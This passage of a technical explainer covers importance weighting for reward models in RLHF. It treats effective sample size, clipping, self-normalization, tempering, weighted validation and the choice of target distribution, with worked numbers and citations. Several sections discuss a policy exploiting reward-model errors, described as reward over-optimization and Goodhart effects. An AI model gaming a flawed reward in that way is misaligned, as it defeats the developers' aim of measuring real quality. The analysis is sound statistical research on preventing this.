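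Other departures from the model reduce the effective number of comparisons. A reported KL divergence is an average over prompts, but the prompts on which the policy has changed most dominate the average squared weight. If the policy has moved 2 nats on half the prompts and not at all on the rest, the average is 1 nat, but the effective number of comparisons is about 190, compared with 5,100 if the policy had moved 1 nat on every prompt.

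Token ratios also have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles, using responses from a fixed copy of the model. They compared the effective sample size of the token ratios with the value that a normal distribution would give. The two agreed at step 10. At step 11, the mean log ratio was −0.15 per token and the effective sample size had fallen below half of the actual sample size, while the normal formula still gave 74 per cent. The formula would not have put it below half until the mean log ratio reached −0.35, three steps later.

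In a smaller model, Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of tokens had become less than half as likely, where a normal distribution predicts 28 per cent. Most tokens had barely changed and a few had changed a lot. Adding up the changes in log-probability over many tokens brings the middle of the distribution closer to normal, but it doesn't restore the effective sample size. If the tokens are independent, their effective sample sizes, as shares of the full sample, multiply, so a shortfall at each token compounds over the response.

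The normal model is more reliable when the policy has changed little. Li and colleagues show that, for small changes, the variance of a token's log ratio is approximately twice the KL divergence, whatever the log ratio's distribution. The error in this approximation shrinks faster than the divergence.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Effective sample size is based on variance, which can be too pessimistic. A weight that occurs once in a billion comparisons may contribute most of the variance, although a dataset of ordinary size will almost never contain it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, therefore looked at the typical size of the error instead. They proved that the number of examples needed is roughly

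n ≈ exp(KL divergence of the target from the source).

If s is the typical spread of the log weight under the target, exp(KL + a few s) examples are enough for an accurate average. With only exp(KL − a few s) examples, even the average of the weights, which should be 1, will probably be wrong. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) replaces these two conditions with a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

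For preference pairs, the KL divergence is 2D, and under the normal model s is 2√D. At 3 nats per response, the threshold is then about 400 comparisons, and a margin of one s multiplies or divides that number by 32. Requiring a small variance would take well over 160,000 comparisons. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) explains that the two requirements differ because the variance criterion applies to mean squared error, which can be infinite even when the average absolute error is moderate.

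A dataset of 278,496 comparisons reaches the variance threshold at a divergence of 3.1 nats and the Chatterjee–Diaconis threshold at 6.3 nats. At 80 nats, the second threshold requires about 10⁶⁹ comparisons. Collecting more labels helps little, because ten times as many comparisons raise the divergence allowed by the second threshold by only 1.15 nats.

Even the more generous threshold does not guarantee a good reward model. By the theorem, the average error of the weighted loss is at most 20 per cent of the root-mean-square loss on the policy's pairs at 1 nat, and at most 63 per cent at 2 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the tightest bounds, so the true errors are probably smaller. But their theorem concerns the average of one fixed function. Training compares many parameter settings and picks the one with the lowest weighted loss, so the losses of all the plausible settings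 must be accurate at once.

### Why a wrong average can look stable

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the danger with an example equivalent to coin tossing. The source is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 repetitions of the 100 tosses, while the variance criterion requires 2.8 million.

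A fair coin gives 70 or more heads about once in 25,000 repetitions, while the biased coin does so more than half the time. A thousand repetitions with the fair coin will therefore probably include none of the results that make up most of the target, and the average weight will typically be around 0.2 instead of 1. Nothing in the sample reveals the error, because the observed weights are mostly tiny and the estimated standard error is small. When a result with 70 heads does occur, its weight of about 3,700 makes the average jump.

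Chatterjee and Diaconis plotted the estimated standard deviation for up to a million repetitions, and it stayed fairly small. They also proved that, however different the two distributions are, a test based on the estimated variance will with high probability pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. That sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows only that the test is flawed in principle. The theorem also doesn't cover versions of the test that first rescale the weights.

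The same thing happens with comparisons of text. Under the normal model, the largest weight in a dataset of 278,496 comparisons is fairly predictable. At 1 nat per response, 0.6 per cent of the current policy's pairs would have a weight above it. The share rises to 15 per cent at 3 nats, half at 5 nats, and 97 per cent at 10 nats. These pairs have the highest probability under the current policy relative to the source, and the dataset contains almost nothing like them.

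The effective sample size calculated from a dataset is too high for the same reason. At 3 nats the long-run value is 1.7, but calculating it from one such dataset would typically give about 100, because the largest weights are missing. So a low value reliably indicates a problem, but a high value is little evidence that there isn't one.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the result only if this average is below a threshold such as 1 per cent. They also give a counterexample, in which half of the target's probability lies on a single outcome that the source rarely produces. The exploit described earlier has the same structure, since it makes up half of the policy's answers but is absent from the data. If the policy is otherwise unchanged, all the observed weights are equal. The effective sample size is then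 the full 278,496 and the largest share is negligible, so neither check reveals the gap, although the average weight does.

### Learning bounds based on the average squared weight

Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to W, the largest possible weight. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give bounds in which the average squared weight does most of the work. For one fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

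target loss ≤ weighted loss + 2W · ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 · E₀[w²] · ln(1/δ) / n).

The largest weight still appears, but it is divided by n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks faster as n grows. In the last term, n/E₀[w²] is the long-run effective sample size. With δ = 0.05, that term alone is 0.03 at 1 nat, 0.25 at 2 nats and 1.9 at 3 nats under the normal model. The bound is uninformative at 3 nats because the loss can't exceed 1. For a finite set of candidate models, the bound also grows with the logarithm of their number.

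Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If one candidate model is wrong everywhere and the largest weight is not too extreme for the sample size, then with some fixed, small probability the weighted loss of some candidate is off by at least √((E₀[w²] − 1)/(4n)). A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on the average squared weight.

Another bound requires only that the average squared weight be finite, even if the weights have no maximum. The error then shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. In their work on unbounded ratios, Liu, Fan and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that some moment of the weights above the second is finite. Language models with a length limit always satisfy both conditions, because they have finitely many possible responses and give each a positive probability.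 Under the normal model, however, the average squared weight at 80 nats is exp(320), which is finite but too large for the bound to be informative.

In one experiment, Cortes and colleagues drew training points from two normal distributions narrower than the target's. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, the average squared weight was finite and weighted training soon found a good classifier. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the average squared weight was infinite, and the classifier's error was still close to 50 per cent after 5,000 training points.

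They also describe a source and target with the same spread but different means, which is how the log weights behave in the normal model. If the means are far enough apart, the observed weights are all negligible. At 80 nats, the largest pair weight among 278,496 would be about 10⁻³⁵, so the weighted loss would be practically zero for every reward model. Dividing the weights by their sum restores the scale, but one comparison then tends to outweigh all the others.

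### Measured ratios in language model training

The available measurements come from policy training, where developers weight whole responses to correct for their coming from an older version of the policy. These weights should be much less extreme than the weights for a reward model, because they involve one response instead of two and the policies are usually only a few updates apart.

Capped weights still degenerate quickly. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using responses up to 10 updates old and capping each response's weight at 8. The effective sample size, as a share of the batch, declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the two policies then rose sharply, and accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed in the same way on school mathematics with responses up to 12 updates old.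 In a task with tool use and answers of up to 12,000 tokens, training with capped weights collapsed at a lag of only two updates. Huang and colleagues expected this setting to be more fragile because of its longer responses and unfamiliar tool calls.

Li and colleagues found that when the fixed copy of the model wrote the responses, the log ratio summed over a response moved away from zero by about 0.7 nats per training step, or a factor of 1,100 after 10 steps. In a separate run, the copy had up-to-date parameters but stored them at lower numerical precision. Rounding alone shifted the summed log ratio on long responses by 8.9 nats, a factor of about 7,300. For long records of agents at work, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that whole-sequence ratios can span several orders of magnitude even when the token ratios differ little from one.

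No published experiment appears to report the effective sample size of unmodified pair weights for a reward model. Anyone with both models can calculate it before training from the log-probabilities already needed for the weights. Ackermann and colleagues first computed weights after their policy had trained on 100,000 samples, so the policy had probably moved much further from its source than the policies in these measurements.

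## How do clipping, self-normalization and tempering control the weights?

Clipping caps the largest weights, self-normalization divides all the weights by their average, and tempering raises them to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows several versions of these methods applied to six invented comparisons, whose exact pair weights average one. The token counts cover both responses in a pair.

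| Comparison | Tokens | Exact weight | Clipped at 1 | Square root | Length-normalized | Power of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 160 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.942 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 200 | 4.41 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.007 | 1.001 |
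| Effective sample size | | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

### Clipping

Clipping replaces each weight w with min(w, c), where c is a cap the developer chooses. With a cap of 1, comparison 6's share of the total weight falls from 74 to 39 per cent. The other five weights stay in the same proportion to one another.

Since the loss is never negative, clipping can only make the weighted loss too low. On average, the shortfall is

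E₁[max(0, 1 − c/w) · loss],

where E₁ is the average over the current policy's pairs. A pair with a weight of 2c counts half as much as it should, and one with a weight of 100c counts 1 per cent as much. Clipping therefore weakens the correction most for the responses that policy training has favoured most.

The next table shows how capping weights at 10 affects 278,496 comparisons, assuming, as before, that log weights are normally distributed.

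| KL divergence (nats per response) | Total weight kept | Effective comparisons, exact weights | Effective comparisons, clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 5,100 | 43,000 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.7 | 10,900 |
| 8 | 1.4% | below 1 | 610 |

A fixed cap stops working when the policy has moved much further. At 40 nats, the largest of the 278,496 weights would be about 10⁻¹⁰, so a cap of 10 would change none of them, even though they would still differ enormously from one another.

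A percentile cap adapts to the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues included one in their regression experiments, clipping estimated ratios at the 90th percentile. At 40 nats, such a cap would give the top tenth of the comparisons equal weight and the rest almost none, leaving an effective sample size of about 12 per cent of the actual number.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) clips pair weights in DPO because extreme values can make gradients explode. The printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and a constant, which would set a floor, but the method as described requires the minimum, to cap the weight.

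A stricter option is to discard extreme examples. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) documents a reinforcement learning library that offers rejection sampling alongside importance weights for policy training. Among the six comparisons, discarding number 6 leaves a smaller effective sample size (2.4) than clipping its weight at 1, and it removes the comparison that best represents the current policy.

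### Self-normalization

Self-normalization divides each weight by the average weight:

wᵢ / [(1/n) · Σ wⱼ].

Self-normalizing over a whole dataset divides every weight by the same number, so comparison 6 still counts 441 times as much as comparison 1, the effective sample size is still 1.8, and the same parameters minimize the loss.

The rescaling is useful when all the weights are tiny. AdamW adds a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, to the gradient size it divides by. With weights of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, this constant would dominate and the reward model would barely learn.

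Self-normalization also helps when developers measure a reward model's accuracy on old comparisons. If the observed weights average 0.2, the plain weighted accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent on those comparisons, even if the reward model gets every one right. Dividing by the average weight removes this problem but adds a bias of roughly

−E₀[w² · (loss − target loss)] / n,

where E₀ is the average over source pairs. The estimated loss is thus too low if the most heavily weighted pairs have above-average losses. The bias disappears as n grows.

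However, because self-normalization always makes the average weight 1, developers should check the average before normalizing. A value far below 1 can reveal gaps in the data.

Normalizing within minibatches, the small groups of comparisons used for each training step, changes the relative weights of comparisons in different batches. Suppose comparisons 1 to 3 form one batch and 4 to 6 another, and the software rescales the weights in each batch to average one. Comparison 3 then gets a weight of 1.93 and comparison 5 gets 0.41, although comparison 5 should count nine times as much as comparison 3.

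Smaller batches distort the weights more. With randomly formed batches of two, comparison 6 counts on average 14 times as much as comparison 1. The factor rises to 64 with batches of three, and it reaches the correct value of 441 only when all six comparisons are in one batch. With a batch size of one, every weight becomes one, so there is no correction.

Under the normal model at 40 nats, the heaviest comparison in a batch of 64 would typically weigh about 30 times as much as the second heaviest. One comparison would mostly determine each training step, so an epoch over 278,496 comparisons would use roughly 4,400 of them, weighted about equally. A developer can avoid this dependence on batch size by dividing by the average weight of the whole dataset.

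### Tempering

Tempering replaces each weight w with w^η, where η ranges from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (the full correction). Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this method exponential flattening in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* and present it as a way to stabilize weighted training when data are limited.

In the first table, the square root and the cap of 1 give the same effective sample size but change the weights differently. Clipping keeps the ratio of 4 between the weights of comparisons 2 and 1, but cuts the ratio between those of comparisons 6 and 5 from 5.4 to 1.2. The square root reduces these ratios to 2 and 2.3. Tempering always keeps the weights in the same order, whereas clipping makes all weights above the cap equal.

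The bias of tempering comes from fitting the reward model to a different target. Instead of the current policy, the target becomes a distribution proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1−η) · π(y | x)^η,

where π₀ is the source policy and π the current one. This target has a simple interpretation if π is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, with the source as its reference. It is then the policy that the same reward model would have produced with a penalty 1/η times as strong. With η = 0.001, the penalty would be 1,000 times as strong.

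Under the normal model, if the policy is D nats from the source, the tempered target is η²D nats from the source and the policy is (1 − η)²D nats from the target. When D is 40, taking the square root of the weights (η = 1/2) puts the target 10 nats from the source and the policy 10 nats from the target. These add up to 20 nats rather than 40 because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift.

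Tempering doesn't repair a badly estimated ratio. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) points out that any power of an unreliable ratio is also unreliable, and proposes estimating the relative ratio directly instead. This problem matters less when the exact ratio is available.

### Length normalization

Length normalization is tempering with an exponent that depends on length. For a response of T tokens the exponent is 1/T, so the weight becomes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

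[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]^(1/T).

For a pair, a developer can multiply the two responses' geometric means or take one geometric mean over all their tokens. The first table uses the single mean over all tokens. Ackermann and colleagues tested weighted preference optimization, a variant of DPO, with length-normalized weights because the method's public code contained no other version.

Length normalization prevents long responses from having extreme weights merely because they contain many tokens. If token log ratios vary independently, the spread of the exact log weights grows with the square root of length. A fixed exponent makes the spread smaller, but it still grows at the same rate. With length normalization, the spread shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of length.

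However, length normalization can change the order of the weights. Comparison 3 has the lowest length-normalized weight in the table, although its exact weight is nine times that of comparison 1. Comparison 3 has only 40 tokens, so its average log ratio per token is more negative.

Length normalization also removes much of the correction for changes in response length. Suppose every token in two responses, one of 20 tokens and one of 200, is 5 per cent more likely under the policy than under the source. The exact weights are about 2.7 and 17,300, but both length-normalized weights are 1.05.

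### Combining the methods

A developer can clip and temper the weights in either order by adjusting the cap. Clipping the weights at c and then raising them to the power η gives the same result as tempering first and clipping at c^η. The order of normalization and clipping matters more. If all the weights are tiny, a fixed cap has an effect only after normalization. Clipping then lowers their average, so the developer may need to normalize them again.

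Ackermann and colleagues combined tempering with relative ratios, and they acknowledge that using both can be considered redundant. Their relative ratios cannot exceed 10, and raising 10 to the tempering exponent of 0.001 gives 1.0023, so no pair could have a weight more than 0.23 per cent above the normal weight of 1. With W = 1.0023, the right-hand side of their error bound is almost the same as for ordinary training. But tempered weights no longer give the loss on the current policy's pairs, so the bound applies to the tempered loss instead.

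### What the exponents in the language experiments imply

Besides their usual η of 0.001, Ackermann and colleagues tested 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The table shows what these values imply under the normal model if the policy is 40 nats from the source when the weights are computed. Forty nats is half the largest divergence in one of their graphs. At that distance, the exact log pair weights would have a standard deviation of 12.6.

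| η | Standard deviation of log pair weights | Weight one standard deviation above the mean ÷ weight one below | Effective share of the data | Policy's divergence from the tempered target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 1.03 | 99.98% | 39.9 |
| 0.003 | 0.038 | 1.08 | 99.9% | 39.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.29 | 98.4% | 39.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 86.6% | 37.6 |

With η = 0.001, nearly all comparisons get almost equal weight, and the reward model's target is practically the source policy. Even at 80 nats, the standard deviation of the weights would be only 0.018. An exponent of 0.03 gives individual comparisons noticeably different weights but still leaves most of the shift uncorrected.

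An exponent of η = 0.001 is too small to approximate the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is how Ackermann and colleagues justify it. They say that responses in their chatbot experiments have 106 tokens, and for that length the geometric mean requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.0094. One geometric mean over both responses would require 1/212, or about 0.0047. An exponent of 0.001 would match responses of 1,000 tokens. The paper also describes 106 tokens as the maximum length, and shorter responses would need an even larger exponent.

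Suppose a response has 106 tokens and the geometric mean of its token ratios is 1.1. Its exact weight is about 24,000, and its length-normalized weight is 1.1. Raising the exact weight to the power η = 0.001 gives only 1.01. Of the tested exponents, 0.01 is the closest to length normalization for responses of this length.

### Choosing the exponent by validation

The best exponent depends on how misspecified the reward model is, how far the policy has moved and how many comparisons there are. Ordinary validation can't find this exponent because it measures the loss on the source policy's pairs. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed weighting the validation examples as well.

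The data are divided into k parts. For each candidate exponent, the developer trains a model on all parts but one, using the tempered weights, and computes

average of w · loss on the remaining part.

Validation uses the exact weights, whatever exponent was used in training. The developer repeats this for every part and chooses the exponent with the lowest average validation loss. Sugiyama and colleagues proved that when each part is a single example, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected target loss after training on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss and any type of model, including neural networks.

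An experiment tested the method by fitting a straight line to a curve, using 150 noisy training points centred on 1 and test points centred on 2. It tried exponents from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and was repeated 1,000 times. Choosing the exponent by weighted validation gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary validation and 0.069 for choosing the best exponent with knowledge of the test data.

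The KL divergence between the two input distributions in this experiment was 2.3 nats, and the exact weights reduced the effective sample size from 150 points to about 10. This divergence is small by the standards of language models, where a policy that has moved 40 nats per response has moved 80 nats per pair of responses.

Weighted validation becomes noisy under large shifts because it relies on the same extreme weights. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) notes that the variance of the weights directly affects the variance of the validation estimate. *Stratified Learning* (2021) adds that the variance may rise sharply with the number of input features.

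Suppose a developer holds out 10,000 old comparisons and the reward model is about 70 per cent accurate. Under the normal model at 1 nat, about 180 comparisons effectively remain and the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. Testing two reward models on the same comparisons reduces the noise in the difference between their accuracies, but the standard error of that difference is still about 2.3 points if they disagree on 10 per cent of pairs. At 2 nats, only three or four comparisons effectively remain.

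Tempering the validation weights would reduce the noise, but the result would then measure accuracy on the tempered target and couldn't show whether the tempering was too strong. A small set of newly labelled comparisons from the current policy avoids this problem. Five hundred comparisons give a standard error of about 2 points however far the policy has diverged, but reweighting was meant to avoid the need for new labels.

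### Information criteria

*Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* lists information criteria as another way to choose the exponent. These estimate the target loss from the training data and add a penalty for overfitting. The criterion in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* adapts the Akaike information criterion (AIC). If θ_η denotes the parameters fitted with exponent η, the developer minimizes

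2 · Σ w · loss(θ_η) + 2 · Tr(J_η H_η⁻¹).

The first term again uses exact weights. H_η is the average second derivative of the loss, weighted by w^η, and measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. J_η is the average product of the loss gradient with itself, weighted by w^(1+η), and measures how noisy the fit is. If training is unweighted, there is no shift, and the model is correct, the trace equals the number of parameters.

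This criterion requires only one fit for each exponent, but it is impractical for large reward models. With a billion parameters, each matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. The theory also assumes a regular model whose parameters the data can determine, but neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption. The weights w^(1+η) can be more extreme than the exact ones, so the penalty is hard to estimate under large shifts.

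### Averaging over exponents

Zhang and colleagues fit a linear regression for each of several exponents, such as 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and average the coefficients instead of choosing a single exponent. To decide how much each fit contributes, they compare the averaged predictions with those of the fully weighted fit on unlabelled target inputs. They also add a penalty for variance, because the fully weighted fit is approximately unbiased but noisy.

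For misspecified models, the error provably approaches that of the best possible average of these fits as the sample size grows. If the model is correct and the penalty increases with the sample size, the average concentrates on exponents near zero.

They tested the method on American birth records, predicting birth weight from the mother's characteristics and details of the pregnancy. The labelled data came from 2016 and the target data from 2024. The table shows how much each method's average squared error exceeded that of the best method in each repetition, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

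| Method | 50 labelled births | 200 labelled births |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over exponents | 1.03 | 0.051 |
| Exponent chosen by weighted validation | 1.10 | 0.070 |
| Exponent chosen by the AIC-type criterion | 1.27 | 0.072 |
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.088 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.097 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.099 |

Averaging did best at both sample sizes. With 50 births, the AIC-type criterion did worse than using no weights, and weighted validation was only slightly better. With 200 births, both were clearly better than using no weights. Clipping hardly improved on full weights.

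The method would be slow for reward models. Ackermann and colleagues' reward model took 42 minutes to train, so training one for each of 11 exponents would take nearly eight hours per update. The theory covers only squared error, a fixed number of parameters and bounded weights. At tens of nats, the fully weighted fit would be a poor guide because it would depend almost entirely on one comparison.

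### How far the target can move

A developer can also choose the exponent from the effective sample size, which requires no labels. Under the normal model, tempering leaves a share of exp(−4η²D) of the data. Since η²D is the tempered target's divergence from the source, the effective sample size determines how far the target can move:

| Effective share of the data | Target's divergence from the source (nats) | Exponent if the policy is at 40 nats |
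|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 1.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.36% | 1.41 | 0.19 |

The second column does not depend on how far the policy has moved. The last row corresponds to 1,000 effective comparisons out of 278,496. At that setting, a policy at 40 nats would still be 26 nats from the target.

Weights that aren't normally distributed may allow somewhat more divergence, but the general inequality between the average squared weight and KL divergence still sets a limit. With clipping, tempering or both, a developer who wants to keep 1,000 effective comparisons in the long run can move the weighted distribution of pairs at most 5.6 nats from the source, while the current policy's pairs would be 80 nats away.

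## Which response distribution should the reward model be trained for?

Developers can use importance weights to train a reward model for any response distribution whose probabilities they can calculate, not just the current policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model depends on which distribution they choose if no set of scores reproduces the labellers' preferences exactly.

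The table compares five targets. The source policy is π₀, the current policy is π, and π₁, π₂ and so on are versions of the policy saved during training. The reward model's score is r, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The numbers a and cₖ are shares of a mixture, and Z rescales each prompt's weights to average one. A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights.

| Target | Weight of one response | Protects accuracy on | Neglects |
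|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | π/π₀ | What the policy writes now | Responses it has abandoned or has yet to reach |
| Source and current policy | a · π/π₀ + 1 − a | The start and the present state of training | Intermediate and future responses |
| Saved versions | Σₖ cₖ · πₖ/π₀ | The whole path so far | Future responses |
| Next policy | (π/π₀) · exp(r/λ)/Z | Responses that further training would favour | Responses that r underrates |
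| Optimum of the KL-penalized objective | exp(r/λ)/Z | The end point of training from the source | The path to it, and responses that r underrates |

### Keeping earlier policies in the target

When the target is a mixture that includes the source policy, no response has a weight below 1 − a. Ackermann and colleagues instead used relative weights, which have the mixture in the denominator and therefore have an upper limit. With a = 0.5, ordinary weights of 0.01 and 100 become 0.505 and 50.5 under the mixture target, but 0.02 and 1.98 as relative weights.

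The floor matters because a policy can start producing responses again after it had stopped producing them. In the earlier answer-length example, the source policy mostly writes 20 or 40 tokens, the current policy mostly writes 60 or 80, and the true reward is highest at 50. The reward model is linear in length. Suppose the developer fits it with unlimited data, trains the policy to the exact optimum with λ = 0.5, and uses the latest policy as the KL reference. The first policy has an average true reward of −5.0. The second policy is the result of the first row.

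| Policy at the start | Target for the reward model | Score per token | Answers of 60 or 80 tokens after training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First policy | −0.039 | 28% | −6.2 |
| First | 90% first policy, 10% source | −0.020 | 64% | −4.6 |
| Second | Second policy | +0.044 | 93% | −5.3 |
| Second | Equal parts source, first and second | +0.011 | 48% | −5.1 |

The reward model fitted only to the first policy wrongly ranks 20-token answers above 40-token answers. Training on that ranking moves the policy back to short answers, and 60 per cent of its answers then have 20 tokens. Fitting the reward model to this second policy reverses the sign of the score, and the policy swings back to long answers. Including earlier policies in the target distribution makes the swings smaller.

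A linear reward model can only push answers to be longer or shorter, so the mixture helps here by weakening that push. In the second row, nearly doubling λ would have had the same effect. A more flexible reward model could use the old comparisons to correct its ranking of short answers without losing its ranking of long ones.

Some training procedures also deliberately return the policy to old responses. In a study of iterated RLHF, Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimization. A reward model fitted only to the last policy's responses would then have to guide a policy that starts from a different response distribution.

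A mixture target can't make up for missing comparisons. For a policy 40 nats from the source, even the largest observed importance weights would be negligible, so every response would have almost the same mixture weight, 1 − a, and the result would be almost the same as ordinary training.

### Aiming at where the policy is going

The current policy becomes outdated as soon as training resumes. A developer can instead train the reward model for the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which is the source policy tilted by exp(r/λ). If the current policy has already reached that optimum with the source as its reference, the two targets are identical. Otherwise, the tilted target has the advantage of not needing a trained policy, because the existing reward model's scores on the old responses determine the weights.

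The factor Z is harder to obtain because it is an average over all the responses the source could write to a prompt. Two labelled responses give a poor estimate, but the source can generate more, and these don't need labels. Without Z, each prompt's weight would depend on an arbitrary constant. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one prompt's scores may all be 2 points higher than another's for no reason. With λ = 0.5, a pair from the higher-scoring prompt would then get e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of a pair from the other.

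*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same target to choose responses for training a policy. It draws responses from the fine-tuned model and rejects some of them using a learned reward model, so that the rest approximate samples from the KL-penalized optimum. It then labels pairs of these responses.

If the KL reference moves with the policy, the next optimum is the current policy tilted by exp(r/λ), as in the fourth row of the first table. A developer without a usable r could extrapolate by raising π/π₀ to a power above one, the opposite of tempering. If the policy has followed the tilted path so far, a power of 1.5 gives the optimal policy for a KL penalty two thirds as strong. Any such forecast relies on the next reward model shifting the policy in the same direction as the last one.

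### The target depends on the reward model

That assumption is shaky, because the purpose of reweighting is to change the reward model, and the new reward model determines where the policy goes. To be fully consistent, a developer would have to solve both problems together:

minimize the loss of r_θ on pairs from π_θ, where π_θ is proportional to π₀ · exp(r_θ/λ).

*PARL* (2023) formulates policy alignment as a two-level problem of this kind, in which the learned policy determines the distribution of the data used to evaluate the reward. *SAIL* (2024) argues that most RLHF methods that use newly generated responses ignore this dependence, but notes that solving the two-level problem directly is computationally intractable for language models.

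Under the joint objective above, the reward model could also lower its loss by steering the policy towards pairs that are easy to judge, without becoming more accurate on any pair. Reweighting avoids this by holding the policy fixed while the reward model trains, but the reward model is then always trained for a policy that an older reward model produced.

Errors in that older model carry over into the weights. If its score is the true reward plus an error e, the tilted target is

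π₀ · exp(true reward/λ) · exp(e/λ), rescaled to sum to one.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the effect of the error as an extra tilt towards spurious features. With λ = 0.5 and errors of one point, a comparison between two overrated responses gets about 3,000 times the weight of one between two underrated responses of the same true quality.

Giving overrated responses extra weight can help because it focuses training where the reward model is wrong. However, a comparison gives evidence only about how two answers differ. Suppose the policy uses an exploit in 99 per cent of its answers. In 98 per cent of its pairs, both answers contain the exploit, so the labels give no evidence about whether people like it. Only 2 per cent of pairs compare an answer that contains the exploit to one that doesn't. An equal mixture of the source and the current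 policy raises that share to 50 per cent, provided the old data contain the exploit.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns of the same problem when developers collect new labels. Reward errors can accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. Old comparisons still contain those alternatives, but weighting the comparisons to match only the current policy removes most of their influence.

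Underrated responses are a harder problem. The policy rarely generates them, so they get little weight, and training does little to correct their scores. Including the source policy in the target distribution helps with those that the source generated reasonably often.

### Where reward errors cost the most

A policy's regret is the difference between the true reward of the best available policy and its own. According to Ackermann and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that, under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret.

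*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds how far a policy's average score can be from its true reward. If T is the reward model's training distribution, then

|average reward error under π| ≤ √E_T[(π/T)²] · √(mean squared reward error under T).

The first factor is the root-mean-square weight. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model's root-mean-square error on source responses is 0.1. Under the normal model, the bound is 0.27 when the policy is 1 nat from the source. At 2.3 nats, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

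The same inequality holds if T is the target of a weighted fit, and it gives a formal argument for making T a mixture of policies. If a policy makes up a share a of T, the ratio π/T can't exceed 1/a, so the first factor is at most √(1/a). With four saved versions in equal shares, the first factor is at most 2 for each. If T is the current policy alone, the first factor is 1 for that policy but has no such limit for the others. The second factor may be larger for a mixture, because a misspecified reward model has to fit a wider range of responses.

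*Chasing the Tail* looks more closely at which errors matter. It ranks a prompt's responses by true quality from 0 to 1 and assumes that the proxy uses the same range of scores but may assign them to the wrong responses. A policy that exactly optimizes the KL-penalized objective then has an average true quality of

∫₀¹ q(u) · exp(u/λ) du / [λ(exp(1/λ) − 1)],

where q(u) is the true quality of responses that the proxy scores at u. The KL divergence is the same however the proxy shuffles the scores. With λ = 0.1, the divergence is 1.3 nats and a perfect proxy gives an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the order of the worst half of responses still gives 0.90, but reversing the order of the best half gives 0.60.

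The paper's conclusion that accuracy among the best responses is what matters holds only if no poor response gets a top score. If the proxy swaps the best tenth of responses with the worst tenth, the formula gives an average quality of 0.33, below the original policy's 0.50.

A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives another example. True quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for responses with a quality between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. As selection for high proxy scores becomes stronger, nearly all the selected responses come from this range. The footnote gives 0 as the limit of their average quality, but the correct limit is 1, because responses near the top of the range need the least noise to reach a high score. Either way, selection almost never picks the excellent responses, even though the proxy scores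 them exactly.

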